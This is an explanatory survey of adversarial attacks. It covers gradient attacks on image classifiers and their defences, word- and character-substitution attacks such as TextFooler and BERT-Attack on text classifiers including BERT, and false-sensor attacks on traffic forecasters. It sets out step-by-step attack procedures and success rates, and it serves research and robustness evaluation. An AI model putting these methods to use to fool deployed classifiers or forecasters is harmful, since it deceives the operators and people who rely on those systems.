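# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and traffic speed forecasters, and how far image defences carry over

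## Adversarial examples in images, and the inputs of text and traffic models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by altering a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. Most of the theory and nearly all of the standard tests come from image classifiers. Researchers have since applied these attacks to text classifiers, which sort passages into categories (spam or not, favourable review or hostile), and to traffic forecasters, which predict speeds on a road network from recent sensor readings.

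In this literature, the attacker changes the model's inputs but not the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker adds false examples to the training data. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer.

Without a limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Image researchers usually set the limit with the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which measures a change by the largest shift in any single input value. The largest shift allowed is called the perturbation budget, ε, and an attack with no other restriction is called a norm-bounded attack. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The usual budget for small images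 is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The panda example used a smaller ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the true answers and the model, including its parameters and gradients. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the true answers. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and often trains a substitute model to imitate the target, then uses attacks built on the substitute against the target. This works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Research before that of Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that one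 adversarial example often fools networks with different designs and different training data. Some image papers use "grey-box" differently. Xu and colleagues apply it to an attacker who needs the target only while training a generator of adversarial examples.

### From a weighted sum to FGSM and PGD

A simple model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score. The budget allows each input to change by at most 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers the others by 0.1. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 add 1.0. If the attacker instead chooses at random whether to raise or lower each input by 0.1, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.001 × √1000, or 0.03,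 which is about a thirtieth as much.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that aligned changes to *n* inputs with average weight size *m* move the score by ε*mn*. The effect of random changes grows only with the square root of *n*, so the gap widens as *n* increases. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with the same weights and budget, aligned changes would move the score by 3.1 and random ones by 0.06. The effect is also strong in a real linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Its error rose to 99% after aligned changes with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1.

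A neural network has no single list of weights, but its gradient plays the same part near any given input. Let *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) be the loss, a number that grows as the output of a model with parameters θ on input *x* gets further from the right answer *y*. The gradient of *L* with respect to *x* lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, keeps only the signs and takes one full step:

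$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from a random point within that range. They compared the attacks at ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale) on a network they had trained to resist them. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

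Those numbers also weaken the linear explanation. If the loss were linear within the budget, the single FGSM step would be optimal and PGD could not improve on it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this by tracing how a network behaves along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The network was more non-linear in that direction than in a random one. So the arithmetic above explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why trained networks are so easy to fool.

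### What the image recipe takes for granted

These two formulas depend on three assumptions that images fit well. The first is that inputs are continuous, so a small step along the gradient gives another valid input. The second is that a small change leaves the right answer the same, because only the limit ε stops the attacker from turning the panda into something else. The third is that the attacker can change every input value, since the whole effect comes from adding up thousands of small shifts.

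Even in images, a small change does not always leave the correct label unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network at a budget of 8/255. They estimate, from a small sample, that about 10% of such images no longer fit their original label. Mądry and colleagues note that with a larger budget, which lets an attacker change every pixel by more than half its range, any picture can be turned into the same uniform grey, so the original label no longer applies.

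Text fails the continuity condition because there is nothing halfway between two words. The assumption that small changes preserve meaning is also less reliable for text, since inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer. However, someone who writes a spam message controls all of it and so can change every input.

Traffic speeds are continuous numbers, so the gradient formulas apply as they stand. But to write to every input, an attacker would have to tamper with hundreds of separate devices, which Liu and colleagues call expensive and impractical. The right answer is the speed at which vehicles will actually travel over the next hour, and a false reading does not change that speed, however large the error, unless drivers react to the forecast. The limit on the attacker therefore has to come from what would pass as a believable reading. Because the right answer lies in the future, someone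 attacking a live system cannot know it, so Liu and colleagues treat the grey-box setting as the main practical case.

### What a text classifier receives

Before a modern text classifier processes a text, a program splits it into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, and rarer ones break into fragments. Each piece has a number, and the model looks up that number in a table to get an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the piece. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and a target of many attacks in this field, has a vocabulary of 30,522 entries and embeddings of 768 numbers each. Later layers combine the embeddings of all the pieces, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for each category.

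Everything from the embeddings upward is continuous, so an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient there. But an FGSM step from the embedding of "good" arrives at a point that matches no entry in the embedding table, so no typed text can produce it. The attacker has to choose among real pieces instead. A text of twenty pieces allows about 610,000 different single replacements, and every further replacement multiplies the total. This is why most text attacks search over word substitutions instead of following a formula.

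Xu and colleagues mention typos among the changes that can fool a text classifier. The lookup table may explain why, because one wrong letter can break a familiar word into several fragments with quite different embeddings. A typo that a reader barely notices may therefore greatly change the model's numerical input.

### What a traffic forecaster receives

The traffic data come mostly from loop detectors, coils of wire in the road surface that register passing vehicles. California's highway authority runs a large network of them, the Performance Measurement System (PeMS), which takes readings every 30 seconds. Researchers aggregate the readings into five-minute steps. Three public datasets appear repeatedly in papers on attacks.

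| Dataset | Sensors | Region | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 207 | Los Angeles County | March–June 2012 | Speed |
| PEMS-BAY | 325 | San Francisco Bay Area | From January 2017, five or six months | Speed |
| PeMS-D4 | 307 | San Francisco Bay Area | January–February 2018 | Flow, occupancy, speed |

The end date of PEMS-BAY is uncertain. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes six months of data but puts the end date at the end of May, while the survey *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2021) gives 30 June. PeMS-D4 contains flow (the number of vehicles) and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is over the detector) as well as speed, according to the forecasting paper *LSTTN* (2024). Many studies forecast its flow, so their errors, measured in vehicles, cannot be compared with speed errors in miles per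 hour.

The usual task is to predict the next hour from the last one, with 12 readings per sensor as input and 12 forecasts per sensor as output. *Adaptive Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2020) uses this set-up on PeMS-D4, and *SAMSGL* (2023) uses it on METR-LA. One METR-LA input therefore has 207 × 12 = 2,484 speeds, close to the 3,072 values of a small colour image. An attacker who controls 20 sensors can change 240 of those speeds. In the equally weighted sum above, that limit would cut the attack's effect to about a tenth. In a real forecaster, some sensors affect the forecasts much more than others, so attackers put effort into choosing their victim sensors, the ones whose readings they alter.

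Sensors count for more or less because the model links them in a graph. Li and colleagues draw a link between two sensors when the distance between them along the road is below a threshold, and give closer pairs a heavier weight:

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(v_i, v_j)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the distances, and pairs beyond the threshold get a weight of zero. Road distance is the right measure because detectors on opposite carriageways can be a few metres apart and record very different traffic.

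Graph convolution is the operation that uses these links. In plain words, it replaces each sensor's numbers with a mixture of its own numbers and its neighbours', in proportions that the model learns. Li and colleagues' version treats the spread of traffic as a random walk over the graph. For the readings *X* it computes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\theta_{k,1}\left(D_O^{-1}W\right)^k + \theta_{k,2}\left(D_I^{-1}W^{\top}\right)^k\right)X$$

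The matrix $D_O^{-1}W$ holds the probabilities of stepping from each sensor to each of its neighbours, and its *k*-th power gives the probabilities after *k* steps. The term for *k* = 0 is the sensor itself. The second half of the bracket runs the walk in the opposite direction, so the model can use both upstream and downstream traffic. The model learns the θ values.

To handle time, Li and colleagues put this operation inside a recurrent network, which processes the 12 past readings in order and keeps a running summary. A second network starts from that summary and produces the forecasts one at a time, using each as input to the next. This design helps an attacker, because a false reading at one sensor enters the mixtures of its neighbours, and an error in an early forecast can carry over into later ones.

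Traffic forecasts are usually scored by mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the forecast and the true value. On METR-LA, Li and colleagues' model had an MAE of 2.77 miles per hour for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and 3.60 for forecasts an hour ahead. On PEMS-BAY, the figures were 1.38 and 2.07. Predicting the historical average gave an MAE of 4.16 on METR-LA and 2.88 on PEMS-BAY, so an attack that pushes the model's error above these values makes it less accurate than the historical average.

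### Image defences

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. The idea is to train the model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two opposed parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts θ to lower the average loss on the altered inputs. In practice, the trainer approximates the inner maximum by running a few PGD steps against the current network for each batch of images, then updates the network on the altered images.

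Substitutes for PGD training that need less computation work badly. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Training on random noise is even less effective, as expected, because random shifts tend to cancel in the weighted sum. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random shifts of ±ε, it got 86.2% of FGSM examples wrong, against 89.4% for a network with no such training and 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples. However, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a PGD training iteration with the usual ten steps takes nine times as much computing time as a normal one.

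The protection also depends on what the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images. White-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples built on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% on examples built on a copy without adversarial training.

Mądry and colleagues write of a guarantee, which a low inner maximum would in principle provide. But PGD finds only *some* damaging change, and a better attack might find a worse one. Certified robustness provides a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the output, or can alter it by more than a stated amount. For the weighted sum, no attacker can move the score by more than 1.0 at ε = 0.1, so a score 1.2 above the decision threshold is safe. Deep networks need more elaborate methods,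 such as computing the range of values each layer could take, or averaging the model's outputs over many randomly perturbed copies of the input.

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and work on the input. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names two kinds. Preprocessing transforms or cleans every input before classification, while detectors flag suspicious inputs. A simple way to clean an image is to compress and then decompress it, which may remove the attacker's pattern along with other fine detail.

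### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Defences that clean the input often appear stronger in tests than they are. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to a coarse grid before the classifier sees it. A slight change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through that step is zero and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. Measured accuracy under these attacks is then very high, but inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker can find them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when computing gradients, by building them on a substitute model, or by a search that needs only the model's outputs. When a defence appears strong only because it hides gradients, the problem is called gradient masking. The solution is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence.

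Adapting an attack to a defence can require only small changes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a defence made of several networks, which had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 under attack at ε = 0.01. Most of that apparent robustness came from a poorly tuned attack. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack, started from larger changes that already fooled the model, lowered it to 0%.

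Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that testers would not have to tune the attacks themselves. One of the four uses no gradients. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), they ran it on nine results for defences that rely on randomness. Accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in every case, and by more than ten percentage points in seven. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for images, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still presents it as the remedy for gradient masking.

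*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defence can withstand several of the best attacks and still be vulnerable. The defence's randomness and its way of combining results from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions were masking the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% with changes limited to 8/255. An earlier version of the paper overstated the damage because a bug had let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size.

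Some cleaning methods do pass such a test. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports adaptive attacks on defences that compress the image. One compressor, Hyperprior, collapsed under these attacks, as defences that mask gradients typically do. Others, designed to rebuild realistic-looking images, did only slightly worse than they had against ordinary white-box PGD.

### The best result on images

Robustness is usually measured as accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The record is 75.28%, reported in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) for a model with a clean accuracy of 93.63%. In July 2026 Bunzel still listed that model as the most robust on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test. A standard ResNet-18 in Amini and colleagues' experiments had a clean accuracy of 94.36%, but its accuracy fell to 49.09% at ε = 1/255 and to zero at 4/255.

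The last point and a half of the record is somewhat doubtful. The underlying network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.71% by adversarial training alone. Amini and colleagues add a step that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, and they acknowledge that this masks gradients. Most of the improvement survived an adaptive attack they built, but they ran that attack on a small ResNet-18, not on the record model. A figure of about 75% still looks sound, because Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, by adversarially training a different type of network without a step like this.

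Much further progress with the same method would take far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, and from the trend across their models they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. They estimate that humans score about the same, because some of the altered images no longer fit their labels. Reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

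Robust models also do worse on unaltered images. Bunzel puts the record model's clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The average gap across all 98 robust models in that category is 12 points, or 7.6 when Bunzel compares each with an undefended model of the same or a similar design.

These accuracies are hard to interpret without their perturbation budgets. Without the add-on, Amini and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 81.10% at a budget of 1/255, 49.12% at 8/255 and 11.97% at 16/255.

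## Attacks that search for word and character changes

An attacker can shift every pixel of a photograph without anyone noticing, but a reader can see every change to a text. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, point out that replacing every word with a near neighbour in the embedding space would produce sentences that look odd to any reader. One earlier method took an FGSM step from the embedding of a single word, then substituted the real word whose embedding was closest to the resulting point. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, object that the substitute may be unrelated to the original, since words with close embeddings do not always have similar meanings.

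The perturbation budget ε has no direct counterpart in text either. Gao and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other. Attacks on whole words usually limit the share of words changed. Neither number measures whether the meaning has changed, so text attacks need separate tests of meaning and grammar. Within those limits, the attacker tries real replacements and observes how the classifier's output changes.

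### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that builds every such attack from four parts. The goal function checks whether an altered text has succeeded and scores the failures, usually by how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label has fallen. The transformation lists the possible changes, such as synonyms from a thesaurus, words from a language model, or misspellings. The constraints exclude changes that would damage the text too much. A constraint might allow only nouns to replace nouns, cap the share of words changed, or set a minimum similarity between the old sentence and the new one. The search method sets which of the remaining changes to try, and in what order.

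The library's example is the review "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier rated positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" made the classifier rate it negative with 100% confidence.

An attacker needs a search method for longer texts. Suppose a review has twenty words and each has eight acceptable replacements, the number Alzantot and colleagues consider. Counting the original word, each position has nine options, so the review has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, versions. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take nearly 400 million years. Even if the attacker may change only four of the twenty words, about 20 million versions remain.

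A greedy search changes one word at a time and does not revisit earlier choices. For this review it needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 queries, plus about twenty more to decide which words to attack first. It works because the classifier returns a confidence score, so the attacker can see that a change has helped even when the label stays the same. But it can miss a pair of changes that work only in combination, because neither looks useful alone. An evolutionary search keeps a population of partly altered texts and recombines them, which gives it a better chance of finding such pairs but takes far more queries. Of the sixteen attacks in the library, eleven are greedy, four are evolutionary, and one, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose its swaps.

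### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later work most often uses for comparison. It is a black-box attack that uses only the label and confidence scores the classifier returns.

TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the score for the correct label falls:

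$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here $F_Y(X)$ is the score for the correct label *Y* on the text *X*, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without its *i*-th word. If deleting the word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves that word up the ranking. It then removes stop words, such as "the" and "when", from the ranking, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

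Starting with the most important word, it gathers up to 50 candidate synonyms. Ordinary embeddings are a poor source of synonyms, because "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and so end up close together. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which have been adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A candidate qualifies if its cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point the same way.)

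One filter then discards any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. Another puts the candidate into the sentence, uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to convert the old and new sentences to lists of numbers, and rejects the candidate if the two lists are not similar enough.

TextFooler then queries the classifier with each surviving candidate. If any of them change the label, it keeps the one of these that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

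Jin and colleagues' examples include this negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler made the replacements in the table below, but their order and the scores are invented to show the procedure. The classifier starts with a score of 0.95 for "negative", and the label changes when the score falls below 0.5.

| Word | Score with the word deleted | Importance | Replacement | Score after replacement |
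|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.70 | 0.25 | engineered | 0.78 |
| totally | 0.80 | 0.15 | fully | 0.61 |
| situations | 0.85 | 0.10 | circumstances | 0.44 |

The replacements accumulate, so the score of 0.61 is for a text that contains both "engineered" and "fully". After the third replacement, the classifier calls the review positive. Ranking the 12 words takes one query each. If eight candidates passed the filters for each of the three replaced words, testing them would take 24 more queries, for a total of 37 including the first query on the unaltered text. With eight candidates for every word, there would be 9¹² (about 280 billion) possible versions of the text.

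Most of the attack's power comes from the word ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler chose the order. Removing the sentence filter lowered accuracy further, to 6.2%, but made the replacements stranger. In a review that compared a film to "a south of the border melrose place", the full attack changed "place" to "spot", and the unfiltered one changed it to "mise".

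### Other transformations and searches

Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug attack misspells words instead of replacing them. It also begins by ranking words. One of its scoring rules replaces a word with the classifier's "unknown" marker and measures the change in the output. Other rules compare the classifier's scores with and without the word, using only the text up to that word or only the text from that word to the end. In the highest-ranked words, the attack then swaps two neighbouring letters, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". Many classifiers of the time looked up whole words in a fixed dictionary, so they treated a misspelled word as "unknown" and could not use what they had learned about the original. BERT splits the misspelling into fragments instead, which can have much the same effect.

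*TextBugger* (2018) combines the two approaches by choosing between character edits and a synonym for each important word. Commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon misclassified its altered texts. Some of the texts that worked on these online services had been built to fool models on the attackers' own computers.

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues uses synonyms but searches for them differently. It starts with 60 copies of the text and changes one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and finds its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, leaving out any that are not close enough. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, and substitutes the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

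To make each later generation, the attack keeps the most successful text from the previous one and breeds the others from pairs of parents, choosing higher-scoring parents more often. Each child takes every word at random from one of its two parents, and the attack then makes one more change to it. The attack stops when the classifier mislabels a text, or after 20 generations. It succeeded 97% of the time against a classifier of IMDB film reviews. A greedy version that made the same word changes without a population succeeded 52% of the time and altered more of the text.

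PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, is greedy but ranks words differently. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, noticed that an important word is a poor target if it has no damaging synonym. PWWS therefore looks for the best synonym of every word before it replaces any of them, and ranks the words by

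$$H_i = \phi(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

where $S$ lists how much the correct label's probability falls when each word becomes "unknown", φ rescales that list into weights that add up to 1, and $\Delta P_i^*$ is the fall that the best available replacement for word *i* achieves. The synonyms come from WordNet, a large hand-built dictionary of English.

PWWS also swaps names for others of the same type, choosing ones that are common in the dataset but never appear in texts with the correct label. Ren and colleagues regard the swap as a slight change in meaning, but in news classification it gives the model some real evidence for the wrong topic.

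BERT-Attack takes its replacement words from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. Unlike a thesaurus, BERT can propose words that suit a particular context. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) leave the target word visible so that BERT's top suggestions for its position are more likely to stay close to the original meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would suggest "dog" as readily as "cat". One pass through BERT produces the suggestions for every word in the text. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews the attack has to remove antonyms with a separate dictionary.

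### Accuracy, words changed and queries

Li and colleagues compared three of these attacks on versions of BERT trained for each task. In the table, the three numbers for each attack are the accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed and the average number of queries per text.

| Dataset (average length) | Accuracy before | Genetic attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
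| AG's News, news topics (43 words) | 94.2% | 51%; 16.9%; 3,495 | 12.5%; 22.0%; 357 | 10.6%; 15.4%; 213 |
| Yelp, business reviews (157 words) | 95.6% | 31.0%; 10.1%; 6,137 | 6.6%; 12.8%; 743 | 5.1%; 4.1%; 273 |
| IMDB, film reviews (215 words) | 90.9% | 45.7%; 4.9%; 6,493 | 13.6%; 6.1%; 1,134 | 11.4%; 4.4%; 454 |
| Fake news articles (885 words) | 97.8% | 58.3%; 1.1%; 28,508 | 19.3%; 11.7%; 4,403 | 15.5%; 1.1%; 1,558 |

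The genetic attack's results for IMDB and fake news come from only 50 texts each. Jin and colleagues' own table gives slightly different figures for TextFooler on Yelp, with a starting accuracy of 97.0%, 13.9% of words changed and 827 queries. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds on an IMDB review, TextFooler took 42 seconds and the genetic attack took 43 minutes.

Older classifiers did even worse. TextFooler reduced a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words. PWWS reduced a similar network's accuracy from 84.86% to 2.00% by changing 3.38% of the words. PWWS was much less effective when there were more than two categories. Accuracy fell from 90.56% to 56.72% on news topics, and from 92.00% to 53.00% on the ten topics of Yahoo! Answers, with more than a third of the words replaced. Gao and colleagues report that DeepWordBug cut accuracy by 68% on average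 for a recurrent network that reads words, and by 48% for a network that reads characters. When Morris and colleagues ran DeepWordBug on BERT, it succeeded on 78.2% of short film reviews and changed 21.2% of the words.

All of these results date from 2018 to 2020, and the classifiers are old. The results still show that a classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary text but have very low accuracy when an attacker uses a few hundred queries to search for changes that fool it.

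Attackers who cannot make that many queries would have to build their texts on a substitute model, which worked badly for reviews in Jin and colleagues' tests. BERT still correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the recurrent network. The attacks also rely on confidence scores, which many services do not display. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) does not need these scores. It first puts random synonyms into 30% of the positions until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time, starting with those that most increase the text's similarity to the original, as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic search then improves the result.

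*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) introduces GAversary, an evolutionary attack that picks words at random and uses embeddings to find replacements. The paper reports that GAversary reduces classifier accuracy more than competing methods do.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each attack has its own constraints. Alzantot and colleagues reported 97% success on IMDB with 14.7% of the words changed. Morris and colleagues ran a faster version of the same algorithm with stricter rules about which words fit the context, and got 73.0% with 4.0% of the words changed. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) identifies the same problem in the field and compares search algorithms with the permitted changes held constant.

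### Does the meaning survive?

Most of these papers included a small study to show that people still understood the altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Jin and colleagues had two judges assess 100 altered reviews. Their labels matched the original ones 92% of the time, and the average similarity score was 0.91, where 1 means "similar" and 0 means "dissimilar". Li and colleagues used three judges, who labelled 91% of original IMDB reviews correctly and 85% of the altered ones. When judging whether one sentence followed from another, their accuracy fell from 90% on the original texts to 70% on the altered ones.

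Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that such questions were too lenient, because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word has altered the meaning. They showed paid online workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes preserved the meaning. A text needed an average of 4 to pass. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 successful adversarial examples. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

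Some attacks clearly change the meaning of the text. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is negative, so the classifier's change from positive to negative is reasonable. An automatic grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. In a separate test on short film reviews, workers saw a mixture of original and altered texts and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They suspected 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals.

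Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9, and put the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, using a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. (They give TextFooler's original limit for words as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues' paper says 0.7.) The search itself stayed the same. Meaning ratings rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 4.18 on short film reviews and 3.94 on Yelp, which is still just below their pass mark. The attack's success rate against BERT collapsed:

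| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's limits | Success with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of this drop in attack success. Without it, success on the short reviews rose back to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check.

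The drop probably exaggerates how robust BERT is, because a limit strict enough to exclude most bad synonyms also excludes good ones. In one of the ten randomly chosen attacks that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changes "this could be a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The replacement seems fair, and it changed BERT's answer from negative to positive with 86.6% confidence. The stricter attack found no replacement it was allowed to use on that review. The stricter attack's remaining successes are also real errors by BERT. In a review that advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" made BERT call the review positive.

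Their comparison of search methods shows that TextFooler had appeared more successful than the genetic attack because it accepted worse replacements. With the same constraints for both, the genetic search was slightly more successful, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) are even more critical in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They studied four word-substitution attacks on BERT, combining people's ratings of single word swaps with a probability calculation, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. Requiring every swap to be acceptable is a very demanding standard when a text contains several. If each swap independently had a 60% chance of being acceptable,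 only 8% of texts with five swaps would pass.

### What readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these reader studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used nine word-based attacks on classifiers for three sets of reviews and showed more than 3,000 texts, each up to 50 words long, to 378 adults. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five originals, without knowing which was which. Participants judged whether each text was positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts, tried to pick out the changed words, and compared those texts with their originals.

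Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of altered texts and 88.78% of originals. They suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of originals, close to what Morris and colleagues had found. When told how many words had changed, they identified 52.38% of them. The attacks differed a good deal:

| Attack | Source of replacements | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected alteration |
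|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |

BAE is another attack that takes its replacements from BERT. Its texts were among the least suspicious, but readers agreed with the original label only slightly more than half the time. This is probably because a language model picks words that fit the sentence, and "terrible" fits after "the film was" as well as "wonderful" does, so a replacement can read fluently and still change the meaning.

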